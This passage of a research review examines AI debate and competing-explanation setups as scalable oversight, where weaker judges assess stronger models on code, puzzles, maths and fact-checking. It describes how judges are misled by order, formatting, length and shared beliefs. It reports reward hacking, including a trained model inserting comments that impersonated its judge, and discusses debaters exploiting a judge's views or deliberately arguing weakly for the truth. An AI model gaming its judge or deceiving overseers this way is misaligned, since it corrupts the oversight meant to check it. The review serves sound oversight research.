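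The final judges in L-Defense and RAFTS can't see the source documents either, and unlike the judges in these experiments, they get no quotations checked by a program. Their setup is therefore close to the arguments-only format, the least accurate of the three. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a story in which it is right. Fact-checkers could reduce this risk by requiring each explanation to quote its sources and having a program check the quotations. This wouldn't require the two sides to reply to each other.

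## Does a second voice help when the judge can see all the evidence?

When a judge can't read the source, a second arguer helps mainly by quoting what the first left out. That help disappears in a *visible-evidence setting*, where the judge sees everything the arguers see. For example, she might have a program and a description of what it should do. With enough time and skill she could reach the verdict alone, so the arguers can only help her check, such as by pointing to the line where the program fails or suggesting an input to try.

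Showing the judge all the evidence is a harder and more relevant test of debate, because Irving and colleagues proposed debate for judges who are less able than the arguers, not just for judges who lack a document. Designers of fact-checkers can also choose this setting, since a program that has retrieved five documents can show them to its judge.

### Nine tasks in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with *direct answering*, in which the judge picks an answer without help. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged. In three of the nine tasks, an article was hidden from the judge. The judge could see all the material in the other six, which were five sets of text questions, on school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college subjects and very hard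 science, and one task with images. Every question had two possible answers.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline. Direct answering is the more important baseline here, because if debate can't beat it, the judge is better off without the arguers.

On the visible text questions, debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate than it was when answering alone. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be due to chance. Only GPT-3.5 gained accuracy, and with four judges, chance would produce at least one result that strong about one time in seven.

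On the tasks with an article, debate beat answering without the article for all but the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it read the article directly. L-Defense and RAFTS may therefore do worse because their final judges don't see the documents.

Kenton and colleagues also cut the debates from three turns to one, with no significant effect on accuracy. One-turn debates of this kind are set up like competing explanations, so this result is unusually direct evidence about the method when the judge can see everything. It suggests little or no gain over letting the judge answer alone. Freedman and colleagues' ArgLLMs, which also had no hidden evidence, did no better.

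The errors suggest one reason. The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, so the judge had the help it needed but didn't use it. In half of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had found an interpretation that supported that answer.

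### Better without the arguments

Elasky and Nakasako (2026) got an even less encouraging result in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. They used GPT-5-mini as the debater with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B as the debater with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The debaters wrote their own solutions and chose their own positions, and the judge decided whether each solution was right.

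Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won one. The researchers then removed all the speeches and showed the judges only the solutions. On the programming problems, the judges were significantly more accurate than after debates. On the puzzles, they did as well as with the best of the other formats. The judges benefited from seeing a stronger model's solution, with no added benefit from reading arguments about it.

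The main problem was that debate made judges accept wrong solutions. In one programming test, GPT-5-nano accepted 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after two separate defences and 90% after a debate. When both debaters were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. With a true-or-false claim, one side must be right, so this mistake is less of a danger for competing explanations.

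Faulty tasks may account for some of the 90%. The researchers had already repaired a first batch, but a fuller review later flagged 646 of the 1,140 problems in the original collection, BigCodeBench. One problem called for a series of dates with both ends included, so January 1 to January 10 should have given ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them. Elasky and colleagues now attribute the high rate to such faults, whereas the first report attributed it to credulous judges. But faulty tests don't explain why the arguments still added nothing on the puzzles, where each solution either matches the target grid or doesn't.

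### A critic that may agree

For their next experiments, with Naman Goyal, the researchers used newer models, cleaner tasks and proposer–critic debate. The critic decides whether to agree with the proposer's solution and keeps that position. Both then speak twice, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This baseline is harder to beat than the 2024 one because the proposer never has to defend an answer it wouldn't choose.

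The tasks were 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier set. In all five pairings the debater was better at the task than the judge. The gap was largest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 in four formats, from the solution alone to the full debate.

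| Debater / judge | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

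Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and did not measurably differ from it in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank to 7 points. The last two columns are nearly the same, so the replies added nothing measurable once the judge had read the critic's opening. In the smallest pairing, the replies changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejection to acceptance, without making the judge better overall.

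Most of debate's gain over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge wrongly accepted a solution on 16.0% of all problems after consultancy and on 8.7% after debate. This share fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. About 26% of the solutions in the Qwen pairing were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly three-fifths of the wrong solutions after consultancy and a third after debate. None of the three judges rejected more correct solutions after debate than after consultancy.

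One programming problem shows how a critic can help without revealing new evidence. The task was to build a branching diagram (a tree) with *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total *s*. The program reported that this was impossible only when *s* was less than *n* or above a certain maximum. Without the critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one easy case, and accepted the program. The critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge then tried a case that neither debater had run, with three points and a total of 3. The smallest total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program tried to build the tree instead of reporting that it was impossible. The judge could have found this case without the critic, but hadn't known to look for it.

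### Two conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarise.

The first condition compares the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who sees only the solution. Based on the published counts, the critic led by roughly 12 to 20 points in the three pairings that gained. It led by less than one point in the smaller Qwen pairing and scored below the judge in the gpt-oss pairing. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that difference can't explain why only three gained, and skill at checking helps only a judge who doesn't already have it.

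To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the pairings that gained, judges checked in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one case, the program printed 4 for an input of 0 when it should have printed 1. The critic named that input, though it misstated the output. The judge wrote a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program doesn't contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Judges in the logic debates of 2024 similarly ignored correct objections.

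Both conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. They also held or failed together every time, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The evidence for the second is also mixed. Kenton and colleagues had found that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. They suspected that weak judges' own reasoning distracted them from the debaters' better reasoning. A judge that reasons badly may do better by deferring to the critic, provided the critic is right.

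Even the judges that gained may have deferred a good deal to the critic, since their scores were within about three points of its score. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, also reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of that drop, but the researchers suspect that much of the judging is "just rubber stamping". That is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking. However, a judge can check superficially and still adopt the critic's conclusion, and no person verified the labels that Claude Opus gave.

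If the judge does mostly copy the critic, debate passes on the stronger model's opinion. That can be useful, but someone who trusts the critic could ask it directly. Oversight is difficult when nobody can trust the critic, and in that case a judge that copies it offers no protection.

### A better judge needs less help

Elasky and colleagues then replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a copy of the debater. They also tried simpler instructions that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer or build its own test. They used the same speeches throughout.

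| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate scores barely changed, while consultancy scores rose by up to 13 points. Half of debate's original gain over consultancy therefore came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse when it was given only one side. With the larger judge and simpler instructions, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

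This fits the first condition, since a judge as able as the critic has little to learn from it. It also means that published gains from debate depend heavily on how well the researchers instructed the baseline judge. But simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because it began to return verdicts that the program couldn't read.

### Two consultants instead of a critic

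Debate uses two models and consultancy uses one, so the extra computation might explain debate's gain. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems with two consultants. Each wrote its own solution and defended it without seeing the other's work, and the judge ruled on both solutions. Adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 71.7 for the larger Qwen pairing, a difference that could be due to chance, and clearly lowered it from 69.4 to 63.8 for the smaller pairing.

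Arnesen and colleagues' judge did gain seven points from double consultancy, but their consultants had to defend opposite answers to the same question. Here both consultants could be right, or each could be wrong in its own way, and neither had to argue that any solution was wrong, so the judge got more advocacy and no criticism. This result rules out extra computation as the source of debate's gain on these problems, but it is only weak evidence against using competing explanations, where one of the two texts always attacks the claim.

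A closer test would have one model argue that a solution is right and another that the same solution is wrong, with neither seeing the other's text. When the critic disagrees, its opening is similar, except that the critic has chosen its side.

### Mathematics, and two objections

The researchers first left out mathematics because grading only the final answer can mislead. In one trial debate, the critic approved a crucial step it hadn't checked, and the final number happened to be right. In June 2026 they added results on difficult competition problems, after correcting many labels in one of the three collections they used.

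| Debater / judge, mathematics | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes, because debate beat consultancy by 15.5 and 6.4 points. These gains are less impressive when compared with the first column, where the judges saw only the solution. The proposer's defence lowered all three judges' scores by 7 to 11 points because it persuaded them to accept wrong solutions. Debate scored about five points higher than the solution alone in the first pairing, almost the same in the second and five points lower in the third. For gpt-oss, the critic only undid the harm done by the proposer's speeches, and leaving out all the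 speeches would have worked just as well.

In a comment on the post, Julian Michael, first author on the 2023 hidden-text experiments with human debaters, raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 tends to favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly. Suppose half the solutions are right and two judges guess at random. A judge that accepts half of them scores 50, while one that accepts 90% scores about 40. Consultancy makes judges accept more often, so it could look worse for this reason alone.

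The researchers replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the judge accepted 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges accepting solutions at random at those rates would score 49.8 and 48.7, so the bias accounts for about one of the 14 points. The researchers also reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, which doesn't reward a judge for guessing "right" and "wrong" equally often. It rose by 13 to 14 points in the three pairings that had gained on code and puzzles. Plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points in those pairings, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two mathematics pairings that gained. These results answer the first objection well, though the gains in plain accuracy are smaller than the headline figures.

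Michael's other objection was that this "sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, because the critic may side with the proposer. He thinks oversight research should test arguers who are really opposed. The researchers agreed that their format is collaborative and said they want to train models in both kinds of game.

Another commenter pointed out that the debater and judge in each pairing came from the same model family and so may miss the same flaws. A critic from a different family might find those flaws.

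### A free critic or an assigned advocate?

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that people can let even an untrustworthy AI system choose which answer to defend, as long as they train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested a version of debate in which one debater defended the answer it preferred and the other had to oppose it. The first debater's choice was right on 84% of the text questions where the judge could see all the evidence. Judges were much better at catching wrong choices, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones, than when they heard only a consultant who chose its own answer. Since most choices were right, overall accuracy on these questions stayed about level for the strongest judge and fell for the weaker ones. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off in people reading ChatGPT's explanations.

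A free critic seems to avoid much of that problem. Kenton and colleagues had suggested letting both debaters argue for the same answer, and when Elasky and colleagues did so, judges caught more wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones. In the Opus pairing, the judge wrongly rejected many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. After reading the critic's opening, it accepted correct solutions 33 percentage points more often. The critic helped mainly by confirming correct solutions, which an assigned opponent can't do.

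But a free critic that misses a flaw makes things worse, because the judge then hears two models support a wrong answer. Going by the published counts, critics agreed with 22% of the wrong solutions in the Gemini pairing and with just over half in the Opus and gpt-oss pairings. An assigned advocate would have had to look for a flaw in each of these and might have found some, but it would also have invented objections to correct solutions. Invented objections are a greater danger in programming than in the puzzles. Even free critics objected to correct programs in 3% to 11% of all cases, usually because they traced the code wrongly, but they objected to correct grids in less than 2%.

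Assigned advocates can also reveal what a model believes, though less directly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue better for positions they hold. The advocate assigned to the true side therefore has an advantage when the model's belief is correct and a disadvantage when it is wrong. Even when the belief is wrong, that advocate still argues for the truth, whereas a critic free to choose its side would not.

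Allowing the critic to agree also does little if it is rewarded only for disagreeing. In one version of the instructions for their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic's reward still rose whenever the judge rejected the proposer's answer.

None of these experiments tested the same judge on the same solutions with each kind of critic, free and assigned, so the two can be compared only across different models and tasks. For now, a fact-checker could gain the free critic's main advantage by letting the writer of either explanation report that it found no good case, as RAFTS does. The judge would learn something from such a report, but she would depend on the writer having looked hard enough.

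## What leads a judge to the wrong side?

A judge who reads two competent explanations can still choose the wrong one. She may already believe it, defer to mistaken colleagues, or prefer one explanation because of where it appears or how it is formatted. The writer can also mislead her by arguing harder for one side than for the other.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied people with strong views about COVID-19. It selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from a survey of 650 Americans. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. They answered once unaided, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant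 over three rounds, and answered again. The consultant defended the right answer about half the time.

| Accuracy (%) | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, because consultancy made their judgements worse. Among sceptics, the lead was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, 60% of mainstream judgements ended up wrong, compared with 39% of sceptical ones. The mainstream judges deferred too much to the consultant, relying too heavily on a single explanation.

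The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so their general views about COVID-19 had little effect on how they judged these claims. Judges' initial confidence is a better test of whether debate can overcome a firm belief. Debate corrected 62% of judges' wrong first answers when their confidence was low, 50% when it was moderate and 33% when it was high.

The comparison with consultancy is also flawed, because the debate judges were a select group with more practice. Rahman and colleagues kept 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged most thoughtfully in the consultancies. In the published version of the paper, they add human judges of claims about climate change and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

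Carro and colleagues chose subjects where a mistaken general belief leads to a mistaken answer. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is unlikely to believe that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and will more readily accept that the government only funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each of the 507 participants took part in only one session.

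Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

People with the wrong general belief gained more from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among those with the right belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. Debate narrowed the gap between the groups from 42 percentage points to 26, but people who started with the wrong belief were still right less than half the time. Overall accuracy with debate was 57.6%, which isn't clearly better than a coin toss. So the experiment shows that hearing both sides weakens a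 mistaken belief, but not that it reliably leads people to the truth.

One remedy is to ask judges how confident they are and set aside the doubtful verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy among people who had read a debate rose from 61% to 74%. However, this leaves many claims without a verdict. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 28% of the answers and improved accuracy by one more percentage point.

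A writer who knows the judge's opinions might also exploit them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The models often dropped their own view for one the judge seemed likely to hold. Assigning the sides in advance prevents this. When Rahman and colleagues had debaters argue both sides, letting them read a description of the judge didn't visibly reduce the judge's accuracy. GPT-4o, playing judges with the backgrounds and beliefs of the study's participants, was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had read the description and 77.3% when they hadn't.

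### AI judges with a belief

Debate had mixed effects when Carro and colleagues used language models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = .068). Three other large models showed no clear change, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debate could add little and could mislead them on many questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

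To study mistaken beliefs, the researchers had each model judge the same debates both when instructed to hold the right general belief about the topic and when instructed to hold the wrong one.

| Accuracy (%) before → after debate | Right belief | Wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
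| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

GPT-5.2 became more accurate when it started with the right belief and less accurate when it started with the wrong one. These effects nearly cancelled out, so its average accuracy only rose from 51.5% to 52.5%. A model that reads two arguments this way uses them to support its initial belief, as people with confirmation bias do.

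However, these judges may have been following their instructions, which told them to respond from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The experiment can't show whether a model that kept the wrong answer was unconvinced or was keeping its assigned perspective because it was told to.

Discarding low-confidence verdicts worked for human judges but would be counterproductive for models. In a further experiment with several judges per debate, models were more confident in answers that agreed with the belief they had been given, whether or not it was true. Model judges that were given a wrong belief but reached the right answer tended to report lower confidence, so a filter would remove verdicts that the debate had corrected.

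### Several judges instead of one

Using more judges might help if the problem is one judge's bias. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the highest accuracy of any human protocol in the study.

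Simple arithmetic explains the size of the benefit. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

In the experiments that supplied these groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. At that accuracy, the formula gives about 63%, close to the 62.5% the researchers found. Voting therefore added about four points, and weighting by confidence changed the result in only two more groups out of 72.

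Voting does harm when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, because it magnifies the tendency they share. People with the wrong general belief were right 44.4% of the time after the debate. By the same formula, a majority of three such people would be right about 42% of the time.

Groups who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate became more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

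Discussion among AI judges sometimes favoured the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave them differing beliefs, and had them exchange views after reading a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. Minority judges given the right belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the wrong belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, these last two rates were 16.5% and 8.6%.

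This suggests that wrong positions can win over more judges than right ones when the panel's members are alike. The evidence is tentative because the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers also note that the judges given wrong beliefs may simply have held on to them more firmly.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 11.1% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Copies of one model are likely to be persuaded by the same bad argument, which a different model might reject. But the mixed panels were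 also more accurate before the debate began, so some of the benefit may come from better-informed members.

Weighted voting avoided the pressure to conform, but it raised accuracy in panels of three Claude copies only from 52.5% to 55.3%, a change that could be chance. Requiring the panel to agree was worst, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, though the researchers counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong. These results favour collecting votes before any discussion and choosing judges that differ from one another. The researchers did not test the two together, because the mixed panels discussed but did not vote.

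### Order, length and style

A judge comparing two texts should prefer the same one whichever she reads first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this by showing models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%.

Models differ in which position they favour. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts in 908 comparisons of summaries when the order was swapped. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in only one. GPT-4o mini had a weaker preference for the second text, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none. The small open models that Carro and colleagues used as judges favoured the first text. When assigned no belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time if the argument for the correct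 answer came first and 42% if it came second.

A judge's preference for the first or second text can bias fact-checkers that always present the two explanations in the same order. L-Defense puts the explanation for "false" first, so a judge that prefers the second text would lean towards "true". A classifier can learn to correct for this in training, but a model used without such training can't.

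*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that formatting mattered far more than answer order for five larger models. The study measured each preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. To test formatting, it gave the models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markup such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who judged some of the same pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, so the models weren't just responding to better readability.

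To test the effect of length, Soumik compared answers with padded versions that were nearly three times as long but added no facts. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models preferred the padded versions, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text. All five models usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete.

His scores for the effect of order were at most 0.04, but they don't necessarily contradict the other studies, because he used two identical texts and let the models declare a tie. A judge can call identical texts equal and still be swayed by order when the texts differ and the choice is close.

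### Does swapping the order help?

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and average the answers. Suppose a judge's real preference for "true" is $x$ and reading a text first adds $b$ to its appeal, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The probabilities she gives to "true" in the two orders are

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+b)}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-b)}}.$$

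With $x = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, she gives "true" 82% when its explanation comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the verdict is "true", which matches her real preference. The average is above one half whenever $x$ is positive, however large $b$ is.

Averaging a judge's answers over both orders of the explanations corrects for the effect of order only if the judge reports probabilities and the effect is equally strong both ways. A judge that reports only a verdict may answer "true" in one order and "false" in the other, which average to a tie.

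Soumik tested that cruder version, declaring a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, agreement with human preferences rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but the gain was statistically significant for only one model. On 200 pairs where one answer was clearly better and the other superficially attractive, accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.5 to 11 points, because swapping turned correct verdicts into ties. Those pairs more closely resemble competing explanations, since the text for the wrong label is also written to look convincing. A true-or-false verdict should therefore use averaged probabilities, though Soumik didn't test them.

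Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing worked better on the misleading pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 74% to 87%, three other models gained three or four points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed the same. Reasoning first also weakened Claude's preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49.

Swapping the order of the texts can't remove a judge's preference for length or style, since the longer text is still longer in second place. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't reveal whether a judge prefers a text for its quality or its presentation. Telling the two apart requires a few trusted verdicts or control over how the texts are presented. Among the fifteen judges tested, cheap models had a strong preference for length and the leading ones had none. Fact-checkers can easily control presentation because they commission both explanations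 and can require plain text of equal length.

Independent explanations also have an advantage over debates in which the sides take turns, because they can be swapped to test whether their order affects the judge. In a debate, a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer the first and had the last word, so it may have earned some of those wins, but the researchers couldn't swap the speeches to find out.

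### Unequal effort

Most fact-checkers have one model write both explanations. The model may write a weaker explanation for the answer it would reject, as ChatGPT did when arguing against the Neptune claim. The difference gives the judge a hint about the model's own answer, which helps her if the model is honest and well informed but misleads her if it is mistaken.

The earlier model of a judge's accuracy shows how useful such a hint is. Suppose the writer's belief is right for 80% of claims, and its explanations differ in strength only because it argues better for the side it believes. The table shows how often a judge who picks the stronger explanation would be right.

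| Extra strength of the believed side | Writer's belief is right | Writer's belief is wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 66% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

As the effort becomes more unequal, the judge's accuracy approaches 80% but never exceeds it, because she is only inferring the writer's opinion from the quality of its prose. To be right more often than the writer, she needs evidence in the texts that doesn't depend on the writer's belief, such as a quotation that contradicts it.

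A dishonest writer is more dangerous because it could deliberately argue badly for the truth, and the comparison would still look fair to the judge. A judge who reads only one explanation at least knows that she hasn't heard the other side.

It is less certain that current models put less effort into the side they disbelieve. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They identified each model's view by asking repeatedly and in different words, then had four models argue both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

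The researchers suggest that people may argue more elaborately for a position they don't hold, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems. Another possible explanation is the judge's own opinions. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of repeated simultaneous debates on a question, regardless of which debater argued for it. If it shared many of the debaters' views, the debaters would have won more often when arguing for what they believed, even if their arguments were equally good on both sides. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether this advantage helps the true side win.

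The clearest sign of unequal effort is a model abandoning its assigned side, as some did in the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues.

A designer can make the contest more equal by requesting many drafts for each side and keeping the most persuasive one, as Khan and colleagues did. A designer can also assign the two sides to different models, but this helps only if the models don't share the mistaken belief. Otherwise, a model with that belief still writes the case for the truth.

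## Can the judge's comparison be used to train AI systems?

A judge who falls for a trick gets one claim wrong, but if her verdicts also guide a model's training, the model learns to repeat the trick. This is a concern for debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed as a training method. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Many tasks have no answer key, so the reward has to come from a judge, often another language model, since people can't rate attempts fast enough. The model can then earn the reward by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of doing the task well. This is called *reward hacking*.

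In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model rewarded for convincing a judge began inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions less than a third of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. The researchers also found that skill at fooling the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. This is probably because the same trick works on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

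### What each reward encourages

The rule that converts the judge's opinion into a reward determines whether a model has a reason to point out another model's errors. Suppose one model writes the case for "true" and another writes the case for "false". Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths the judge assigns to the two texts, in log-odds, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ convert log-odds into a probability.

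If a single explainer is rewarded for persuading the judge, the model defending "true" earns $\sigma(a)$, the judge's confidence in its answer. It can raise $a$ with better evidence or with a more confident tone, and the reward doesn't favor evidence over tone. The model also gains nothing by admitting a weakness in its own case.

If two explainers are rewarded separately, they earn $\sigma(a)$ and $\sigma(b)$, each from a judge who has read only that explainer's text. Either may still argue against the opposite answer, since this makes its own more believable. But neither gains by pointing out a mistake in the other's text, because the judge who sets its reward hasn't seen that text.

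Two models can be trained as rivals, each rewarded for winning. The judge reads both texts. The model defending "true" receives a reward of $\sigma(a-b)$, and its opponent receives $1-\sigma(a-b)$. The first model can increase its reward by lowering $b$ as well as by raising $a$, so it benefits from exposing errors in its opponent's text.

The table gives the reward of the model defending "true" in an invented example. Both texts start with a strength of 1. Using a rhetorical trick adds 1 to a text's strength, and exposing an error subtracts 1 from the other text's strength.

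| Reward scheme | Start | It uses the trick | Both use the trick | It exposes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer | 73% | 88% | – | – |
| Two, rewarded separately | 73% | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Two rivals | 50% | 73% | 50% | 73% |

When two models compete, exposing the other's error helps a model as much as using the trick does, and the trick gives neither an advantage once both use it. Both keep using it, though, because a model that stopped while the other continued would lose.

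Two things limit the incentive to expose errors. First, a rival can't identify a particular mistake without reading the other text, so rivals who write independently can only attack the arguments they expect. Second, the reward depends on what the judge believes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Similarly, a false accusation that the judge believes lowers $b$ as much as a true one.

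### Training against a critic

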